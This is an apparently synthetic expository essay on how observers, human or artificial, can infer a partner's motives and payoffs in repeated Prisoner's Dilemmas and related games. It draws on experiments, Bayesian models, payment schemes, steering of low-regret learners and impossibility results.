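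Money clearly changes what people do. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) ran four one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas that differed only in how much mutual cooperation paid. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payment increased. Someone who wanted only money and never erred would have defected in all four games. The participants expected others to cooperate more when mutual cooperation paid more, and so did people in a follow-up experiment who only guessed what others would choose. People can evidently predict how a change in payoffs will affect strangers' average behavior, which is easier than working out one partner's motives.

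### People playing people

When the other player is a person, distrust is again a possible reason to defect. Duffy and colleagues use estimates from a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette to calculate that about 63% of people who have played 25 games would cooperate with another person at δ = 0.7. The rate among students facing the program was 76%. Distrust may account for part of the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

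Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, pooled data from 17 papers, covering 161 sessions and 2,612 participants. They found little support for the idea that people cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium. A stricter threshold predicted behaviour better. It is the δ at which starting by cooperating becomes the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects. In the example game, this threshold is 0.6, while cooperation can be an equilibrium from 0.5. A player with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.55 could therefore defect out of ordinary caution.

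Fudenberg and Karreskog then simulated players who all start with the same tendencies. If a player's opening move earns a positive total in one game, the player becomes more likely to open the next game the same way. After the opening move, all players respond to the previous round with the same fixed probabilities. This simple model predicted average cooperation in new sessions slightly better than the machine-learning methods they tried. Some real participants defected almost all the time, but adding a separate type for them did not improve the predictions.

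The simulations also show how much chance can matter. In one treatment, where δ was 0.11 above the stricter threshold, Fudenberg and Karreskog simulated 1,000 groups of 14 players for 10,000 games each. The middle 90% of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0% to 79%, even though all the players had the same payoffs and learned in the same way. An observer that met one of the groups at 0% would see only defection, and could easily infer that its members had an unusual reward for defecting. Fudenberg and Karreskog warn researchers against a similar mistake, ignoring learning and so exaggerating the differences between participants.

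Other economists have estimated people's strategies without estimating their payoffs. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, describe each strategy as a small machine with a few internal states. One machine cooperates with probability 85% until the other player defects, and with probability 15% from then on. Their Bayesian method estimates how many different machines a group of people uses and what they are. In data from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimates pointed to two types of strategy. People rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but too mildly to support cooperation in equilibrium.

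If punishment is mild, a player who cares only about their own money would gain by defecting. An observer that assumes equilibrium would therefore have to explain any steady cooperation by inferring that the players value the gain from defecting less than the money implies. But they may have cooperated because they expected harsher punishment than they would have received.

Romero and Rosokha (2017) found always-defect among the strategies people use in longer games, along with tit-for-tat and cooperating until the other player defects. They caution that the usual way of estimating each strategy's frequency can miss responses to events more than one round back.

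### Judging a partner by its actions and its face

In the experiments so far, an observer might infer people's motives. In *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), Terada, de Melo and colleagues studied how people themselves infer another player's motives. They used existing data from 711 participants, who each played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a counterpart with a face. The counterpart followed either an extortionate strategy, designed to take the larger share of the gains, or a generous one. Before the game, participants received a cue that the counterpart's reputation was good, bad or unknown.

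The counterpart's expressions followed one of three scripts. In the cooperative script, the counterpart showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. The competitive script reversed these two expressions, and the third script kept the face neutral. Combining three reputations, two strategies and three scripts gave 18 conditions.

The model describes a partner by an angle θ, which sets how much it values each player's points:

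$$U = \cos\theta \cdot R_{\text{own}} + \sin\theta \cdot R_{\text{other}}.$$

A partner with an angle of 0° cares only about its own points, and one at 45° cares equally about both players' points. The model applies a softmax rule to the four possible outcomes and adds the probabilities of the two in which the partner cooperates. With the example payoffs and a precision of 1, the predicted cooperation rate is 12% at 0° and 73% at 45°. The probability of each facial expression depends on how the outcome compares with the best one available to the partner. The model bases its prior on the reputation cue, then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the angle after each round from the partner's action and facial expression.

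The angles the model inferred correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the counterpart's reputation, and its forecasts of cooperation in the last round correlated at 0.42 with participants' own forecasts. The model thus accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings and 18% of the variation in forecasts. Terada and colleagues suggest that people may combine actions and expressions by Bayesian inference, but they did not compare their model with a simpler one, such as a count of how often the counterpart had cooperated, which might have fitted the data equally well. They acknowledge that they ignored differences between participants and did not check their assumptions about how motives produce expressions.

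Facial expressions could also reveal something actions cannot. The standard partner and the loner have the same payoff gaps, so a single round's actions never distinguish them, but an honest expression after one round of mutual defection could. The loner likes mutual defection as much as any outcome, while the standard partner much prefers to exploit a cooperator. If both are selfish, the model's formula with a precision of 1 gives the standard partner a 98% chance of a neutral face after mutual defection, and the loner no chance of one.

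The counterpart in this experiment was a program with scripted facial expressions and no rewards of its own, so there were no real motives against which to check the participants' ratings. The ratings changed with the program's expressions as well as with its strategy. A partner that can choose its expressions could presumably make an observer think better of it without treating the observer any better.

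### Competitive players who meet only competition

Observers can also cause the behaviour they judge. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) inferred from earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that cooperative people believe some others are cooperative and some competitive, while competitive people believe nearly everyone is competitive. The explanation is that a competitive player provokes competition even from partners who would rather cooperate, then mistakes that response for the partners' character. Psychologists called this the triangle hypothesis.

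A calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all partners play tit-for-tat, the other half always defect, and each match lasts 20 rounds. A player that uses tit-for-tat sees the first kind of partner cooperate in every round and the second in none, so it can easily tell them apart. A player that always defects sees the first kind defect in 95% of rounds and the second in 100%. If it ignores the effect of its own defections, it will conclude that both kinds strongly prefer to defect. Longer matches make the two kinds look even more alike, so a player that keeps defecting because of this belief may not correct it, a problem covered in the next section.

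The evidence that people differ in this way is mixed. Among 70 students, the pattern appeared in a game much like the original ones, but not in one that gave players a wider choice of actions. That suggests the pattern depends partly on having only two moves, which leaves players no milder way than defecting to protect themselves. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, noted that some data seemed to contradict the hypothesis, and that differences in how people process information could explain the findings instead. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, also thought earlier tests had left the hypothesis in some doubt, and tested whether the pattern came from stable types of people or from the roles they were playing.

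People's beliefs about others are often fairly accurate. Gill and Rosokha asked participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma which strategies they thought others would choose. Their initial beliefs matched actual behaviour quite well and became more accurate with experience. However, the question did not cover others' motives.

### From people to artificial agents

The calculation about provoked defection applies to any observer whose partner retaliates. An artificial observer that always defects will have the same trouble distinguishing tit-for-tat from always-defect unless its model includes how the partner responds to the observer's moves. As in the simulated groups, learning agents with identical rewards can end up behaving very differently after different early experiences.

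The rates at which people defect are a much poorer guide. Fewer than 1% of the people in the two online samples always defected, which could help an observer set its prior for a human partner. The rate among artificial partners depends on who builds them, and a program that always defects can be written in one line of code. An observer also has no reason to expect a program to get bored, guess at the last round or carry over habits from ordinary life, unless its designers trained it on human behaviour.

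People may play differently when their partner is a machine. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, ran online experiments that replaced human opponents with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on which opponent they faced and how it played, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their choices better when the algorithm maximised profit. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a GPT-5.2 chatbot they could talk to. At first they cooperated about as much as people in an earlier experiment had with each other. An artificial observer that estimates a person's rewards should therefore consider that the person may be responding to their beliefs about machines.

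## Changing what the partner faces in order to learn more

An observer convinced that its partner will always defect has no reason to cooperate, so it defects too. It then gets no evidence of how the partner would respond to cooperation. The competitive players that Kelley and Stahelski described may be in this position. To get out of it, an observer has to change what the partner faces by cooperating, offering payments or watching the partner play with others.

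### A false belief that play confirms

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each strategy must be a best reply to what the other player would really do.

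Suppose the partner defects in the first round and afterwards copies the observer's last move. The observer believes the partner always defects, so it defects in every round. The partner then does the same, as the observer predicted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer's discounted payoffs total 10. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have earned nothing in the first round and 3 in every later one, for a total of 27. The partner's rule is a best reply to constant defection, so neither player sees a reason to change.

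Estimating rewards doesn't help, because an observer that always defects gets no data on the gap against cooperation.

The observer could test its belief by cooperating, which loses 1 point per round against a true defector. Suppose it cooperates for two rounds and goes back to defecting if the partner defects in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, this loses 1.9 points against a true defector and gains 17 against the copying partner, so the test is worthwhile if the observer thinks the chance of a copying partner is more than about 10%. An observer that is 95% sure of a true defector will rationally never run the test, and will stay 95% sure forever because both kinds of partner answer defection with defection. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1%.

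### Paying the partner to switch

Paying a partner a bonus of known size for cooperating makes it possible to estimate β and the gap g separately, whereas passive data give only their product. If the partner follows the softmax rule, a bonus of b points changes its log-odds of defecting from βg to β(g − b). Suppose it defects 88% of the time without a bonus and 27% of the time with a bonus of 3 points. Its log-odds fall from about 2 to about −1. A 3-point bonus therefore lowers them by about 3, so β is about 1 and g is about 2. This calculation assumes that the partner values a bonus point as much as a point from the game.

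If the partner never errs and considers only the current round, the observer can raise the bonus for cooperating until the partner switches. Suppose the observer cooperates in every round and adds 0.3 points to the offer each time. A constant defector with the standard payoffs refuses 1.8 and accepts 2.1, so its gain from defecting must lie between those values. Over the six refusals, the observer loses 6 points compared with mutual defection. The deal at 2.1 is also unprofitable if the bonus comes out of the observer's own payoff, because it keeps only 0.9 of its 3 points and would get 1 from mutual defection.

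The observer could lose fewer points on the test by defecting while it makes the offer. The partner then gets 1 for defecting and b for cooperating, so it should accept 1.5 points. The observer would keep 3.5 of its 5 points, and it would lose nothing by testing if the partner refuses. This measures only the partner's gap between defecting and cooperating when the observer defects, but it shows whether the partner responds to incentives at all.

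Some partners will never switch to cooperating. After 100 defections, the observer with the mixed model from earlier assigned 48% probability each to a fixed script and an exact maximiser. If the partner now refuses 3 points for cooperating with a cooperator, the maximiser is ruled out and the probability of a script rises to about 93%. If the observer knows that all payoffs lie between 0 and 5, no maximiser of those payoffs should refuse 6 points. A partner that refuses them may be a script, may not believe the offer, or may have no use for points.

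The bonus needed to get a partner to cooperate also depends on whether it comes from a third party or from the observer's own score. A spiteful partner, with a weight of −1 on the observer's points, has a gap of 5 against cooperation, so a third party would have to offer more than 5 points. If the bonus comes out of the observer's score, anything above 2.5 is enough, because the partner also values each point the observer loses. A partner that simply enjoys defecting and has the same gap needs more than 5 points from either source.

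### Partners that learn from past payments

Raising the bonus fails as a method if the partner is a learner that responds to its whole history. A partner that uses Hedge, the algorithm described earlier, favours whichever action would have earned more so far. Suppose the observer cooperates for 100 rounds without a bonus, and defection builds up a lead of 200 points. The observer then raises the bonus by 1 point every 50 rounds. The lead grows to 250 and starts to shrink only when the bonus reaches 3. It disappears at about round 333, when the bonus is 5. The observer concludes that the gap is between 4 and 5, when it is really 2.

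*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting a principal, an outsider that watches the game, add payments to the agents' rewards. The method assumes only that the agents have low regret. With one agent and two actions, it amounts to raising the bonus for cooperating by a fixed step after each defection, lowering it by the same step after each cooperation, and reporting the average bonus as the payoff gap between the two actions. If payoffs range over 5 points and the principal has 10,000 rounds, the step is about 0.07 points.

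The proof treats the payments as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its reward plus payment and the principal tries to minimize the same sum. The principal's payments for the different actions must add up to a fixed total, so its best choice is to cancel the differences between the agent's rewards exactly. When two low-regret players play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium, so the average payments reveal these differences. In the example, they approach 6 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting, which gives the true gap of 2.

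Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent has m actions, and its total regret after T rounds is at most C√T. The method then finds the reward differences to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{m^3 + C^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can always succeed in fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, because over so few rounds the regret an agent is allowed is enough for it to behave as though its rewards were slightly different.

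With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and pays the others to play each combination of actions in turn. It also sends every agent a private signal, and each agent must have low regret for each signal separately. Otherwise, an agent could enter its own phase with a large lead from earlier rounds and ignore the new payments for a long time. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. The total payment grows roughly in line with the number of rounds, at about 5 points per round in the example. Even then, the method can't distinguish the standard partner from the loner.

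A partner that follows a fixed script of constant defection breaks the assumption of low regret. The bonus would climb until all 10 points went to cooperation, and the estimated gap would approach 10. Constant defection therefore still inflates the estimate, but this time the observer can tell that something is wrong, because no gap in this game can exceed 5. A partner that kept refusing 10 points would have a regret of at least 5 per round.

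### Watching the partner in different company

An observer that can't give up points to test its partner may be able to watch the same partner with other people. Suppose a cook gives up 1 point to pass an ingredient to a colleague who gains 4 points from it. The cook may care about the colleague, or may just like passing things. If the cook also passes ingredients to someone who gains nothing from them, liking to pass things explains the behavior better than caring about the recipient does.

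In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis turn this idea into a theorem. Agent i has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which depends on the situation s and its own action, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$. In a group of n agents, it acts on

$$R_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

The altruism level works like the weight w in earlier examples, but applies to the other agents' average reward. The model assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others.

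The theory assumes that the agents play a softmax equilibrium with known precision. Observing them in only one group leaves their intrinsic rewards ambiguous. But if the observer sees each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough, it can determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Adding one agent to the original n is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least twice. Whether the behavior differs enough is hard to check in practice. The theory also excludes a partner that never varies its action, because a softmax player with finite precision gives every action some probability.

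Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two Bayesian methods on simulated agents. One assumes the agents play a softmax equilibrium. The other first estimates how they behave and then favours rewards under which that behaviour is nearly a softmax response to the other agents. The first test used random games with 3 players, 512 situations and 5 actions. The observer had 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among four groups drawn from a pool of 4 agents. An error of 1 means the estimates were no better than guessing.

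| Error in estimated altruism | One group | Several groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, near-softmax method | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Random games, equilibrium method | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Kitchen, near-softmax method | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The equilibrium method did well even with one group, perhaps because the simulated agents actually played a softmax equilibrium. It was less reliable with four players. Two existing methods, which were given only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

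The kitchen test used a small version of the cooking game Overcooked, with three chefs, two of whom work at a time. One chef's reward came from delivering meals, another's from cooking, and the third's from both. All three were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Observing the chefs in several pairings reduced the error in the estimated intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. Villin and Dimitrakakis then built artificial partners with adjustable levels of altruism, which used the estimated rewards to help a chef. With estimates from several pairings, the partners behaved almost as if they knew the true rewards. With estimates from one of the existing methods, making a partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef do worse.

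That is the practical danger of confusing what an agent wants with how it feels about others. But the chefs were programs that followed the model's assumptions, so the experiments don't show that the method works on people or on partners whose altruism depends on whom they are with.

### Varying the observer's own play

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) describes an earlier proposal that needs no payments or extra agents. Two agents share a reward function that only the second knows. The first agent announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the second responds. In one example, the first agent can unlock doors while the second walks to a target. Each choice of doors to unlock creates a new maze, and the second agent's route through it gives new information about where the target is.

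They prove that if the first agent could create any environment, there would be one in which a single optimal response reveals the whole reward function, apart from its zero point and scale. Finding that environment generally requires already knowing the reward function, so an observer has to approach it by trying one policy after another. The method also assumes that both agents want the same thing, so its guarantee doesn't apply in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though an observer there can still use the idea.

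In the two-round example from earlier, the observer can vary its promise, so that it answers first-round cooperation with cooperation only with probability q. A partner that never errs and believes the promise then cooperates in the first round if

$$\delta q(T-P) \geq T-R.$$

With δ = 0.9, the standard partner switches when q reaches 56%. If the observer has already used a bonus to learn that T − R is 2, it can calculate from this switching point that T − P is 4. Neither single-round play nor payments could reveal that value. No promise will make the loner switch, because its T − P is 0.

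The table shows how large a bonus is needed to make each of five partners cooperate in a single round in which the observer cooperates. The partner that enjoys defecting gets 3 extra points whenever it defects.

| Partner | Bonus from a third party | Bonus from the observer | Promise to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 2 | above 2 | 56% or more |
| Loner | above 2 | above 2 | never |
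| Enjoys defecting | above 5 | above 5 | never |
| Spiteful (w = −1) | above 5 | above 2.5 | never |
| Fixed script | never | never | never |

All five would defect in every round against an observer that always cooperated. The three tests together distinguish them, as long as the partner believes the offers and responds to each one based only on that offer.

### When low regret is not enough

Without payments, the observer can't rely on the partner's low regret alone to steer it. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an observer that wants to steer a low-regret partner to a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best outcome the observer could get by committing to one strategy and letting the partner choose its best reply. In Chicken, a driver who commits to going does well if the other driver would then yield, but badly if the other would rather crash. The observer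 therefore has to know the partner's payoffs or learn them during play.

They prove that no observer can always reach the Stackelberg payoff against a low-regret partner whose payoffs it doesn't know. They construct two games that differ only in the partner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the observer uses, there is a low-regret partner against which it reaches the Stackelberg payoff in one game but falls short by a fixed amount per round in the other, however long they play. Knowing that the partner has one of these two sets of payoffs doesn't help. The observer could steer the partner successfully if it knew which set was correct, so the obstacle is learning the payoffs. Low regret limits how much the partner loses over the whole game, but leaves it a lot of freedom in how it responds to any particular test.

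The observer can do without the full payoff table if it knows approximately which of its own mixed strategies make each of the partner's actions the best reply. It can then choose a strategy slightly inside the region where the reply it wants is best, so that the partner strictly prefers that reply. The observer can also use a payoff estimate that is correct up to scale and up to amounts the partner can't influence.

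Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show two ways to get this knowledge if the observer knows more about how the partner learns. In the first, the partner has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have been better in the last round. If the observer cooperates half the time, the earlier partner, with a gap of 5 against cooperation and −2 against defection, shifts towards defecting, just as the standard partner does. If the observer cooperates a quarter of the time, the earlier partner shifts towards cooperating, while the standard partner still shifts towards defecting. The observer can find the earlier partner's point of indifference, 2/7, by repeatedly halving the range of possible cooperation rates. This point shows that the gaps are in the ratio 5 to −2.

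In the second case, the observer knows the partner's exact update rule, including its step sizes. The observer plays each of its own actions many times and infers the partner's payoffs from how the partner adjusts, averaging out any noise, including noise the partner might add deliberately to hide its payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* also notes an earlier result suggesting that an observer can learn to steer partners that have low regret over every stretch of the game, not just over the whole game.

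Steering can be slow even with this knowledge. If the partner's total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. This rate is essentially the best possible.

### Partners that outlast every test

Some partners respond to cooperation only after more rounds than the observer is willing to try. Suppose the partner cooperates only if the observer has cooperated in at least half of all rounds so far. After 100 rounds of mutual defection, the observer would have to cooperate for another 100 rounds, losing 100 points, before it saw any response. A longer period of defection would require more rounds of cooperation and lose the observer more points.

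With a discount factor of 0.99, the observer loses 63 points in present value over those 100 rounds, and the later cooperation adds 73. The test is therefore worth running only if the observer is at least about 87% sure that it has met this kind of partner, compared with 1% for the partner that copied the last move.

Such partners are not especially strange. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, point out that fictitious play, a classic learning rule that responds to the other player's average past behaviour, also becomes slower to adapt as the game goes on. They ask whether an observer could still learn to cooperate with every partner that eventually forgives. In their game, both players choose one of N actions and get 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. With these partners, repeating any one action forever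 gives the observer a fixed long-run average payoff for that action, whatever happened before.

If the observer eventually settles on one action, a partner that knows its algorithm can play at random until the observer has almost certainly settled, then reward only an action that the observer was unlikely to choose. With ten actions, the observer then gets at least 0.8 points per round less than it could have, apart from an arbitrarily small amount. This resembles the trap at the start of this section, since the observer stops testing too soon and never finds the better option.

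If the observer never stops testing, the partner can predict how long the observer is likely to stay with each action. The partner plays at random for that long and starts to match only if the observer continues with the same action, which it probably won't. The observer then averages about 0.1 points per round, although it would have averaged close to 1 by sticking with any action. Randomising the length of the tests doesn't help, because the partner can wait longer than a test is at all likely to last.

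A partner built to defeat one algorithm is an extreme case. For observers that may either settle or go on testing, the partner in the proof might not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling out such partners by assuming that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense given its beliefs about the observer. But an observer that fixes its schedule of tests in advance still can't conclude from a series of refusals that a longer test would also have failed.

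Tests can do lasting damage too. If a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, an observer that defects once to see what happens ends cooperation for good. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the standard payoffs, this reduces the observer's total discounted payoff from 30 to 14.

### Partners that know they are being tested

A partner that knows how the observer will use its responses may respond misleadingly. Suppose the observer raises its bonus by 0.3 points per round until the partner cooperates, and then pays that bonus permanently. A partner with a gap of 2 would gain only 0.1 points per round by accepting 2.1. If it waits until the bonus reaches 6, it gives up that small gain for 13 rounds and then earns 9 points per round instead of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is clearly better. The observer then infers a gap of about 6, the same kind of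 overestimate it would have made by watching a constant defector.

The observer could remove this incentive by drawing each bonus at random, whatever the partner did before. Accepting every offer above 2 would then be the partner's best choice, but only if it didn't expect the observer to use the answers later.

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem can persist however long the game lasts. One player knows which game they are playing, and the other has only an imperfect signal. Each chooses a learning algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the paper studies pairs of algorithms in which neither player could gain by switching. The informed player can always get its Stackelberg payoff in some such pair. In some games, however, no such pair gives the other player its own Stackelberg payoff on average, even if its signal is almost perfect.

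The proof uses two equally likely games that differ only in the informed player's payoffs. The uninformed player would like to commit to one action in the first game and another in the second, but the informed player prefers the outcome of the first commitment in both. If the uninformed player acted on what it learned, the informed player would do better in the second game by behaving as if it were in the first.

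In some stable pairs, the uninformed player still learns which game it is in, but it can't use that knowledge to get its Stackelberg payoff. If it could, the informed player would have had a reason to hide which game it was. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the uninformed player can reach that payoff if its information comes from outside the game and becomes more accurate over time, because the informed player then can't change what the uninformed player learns.
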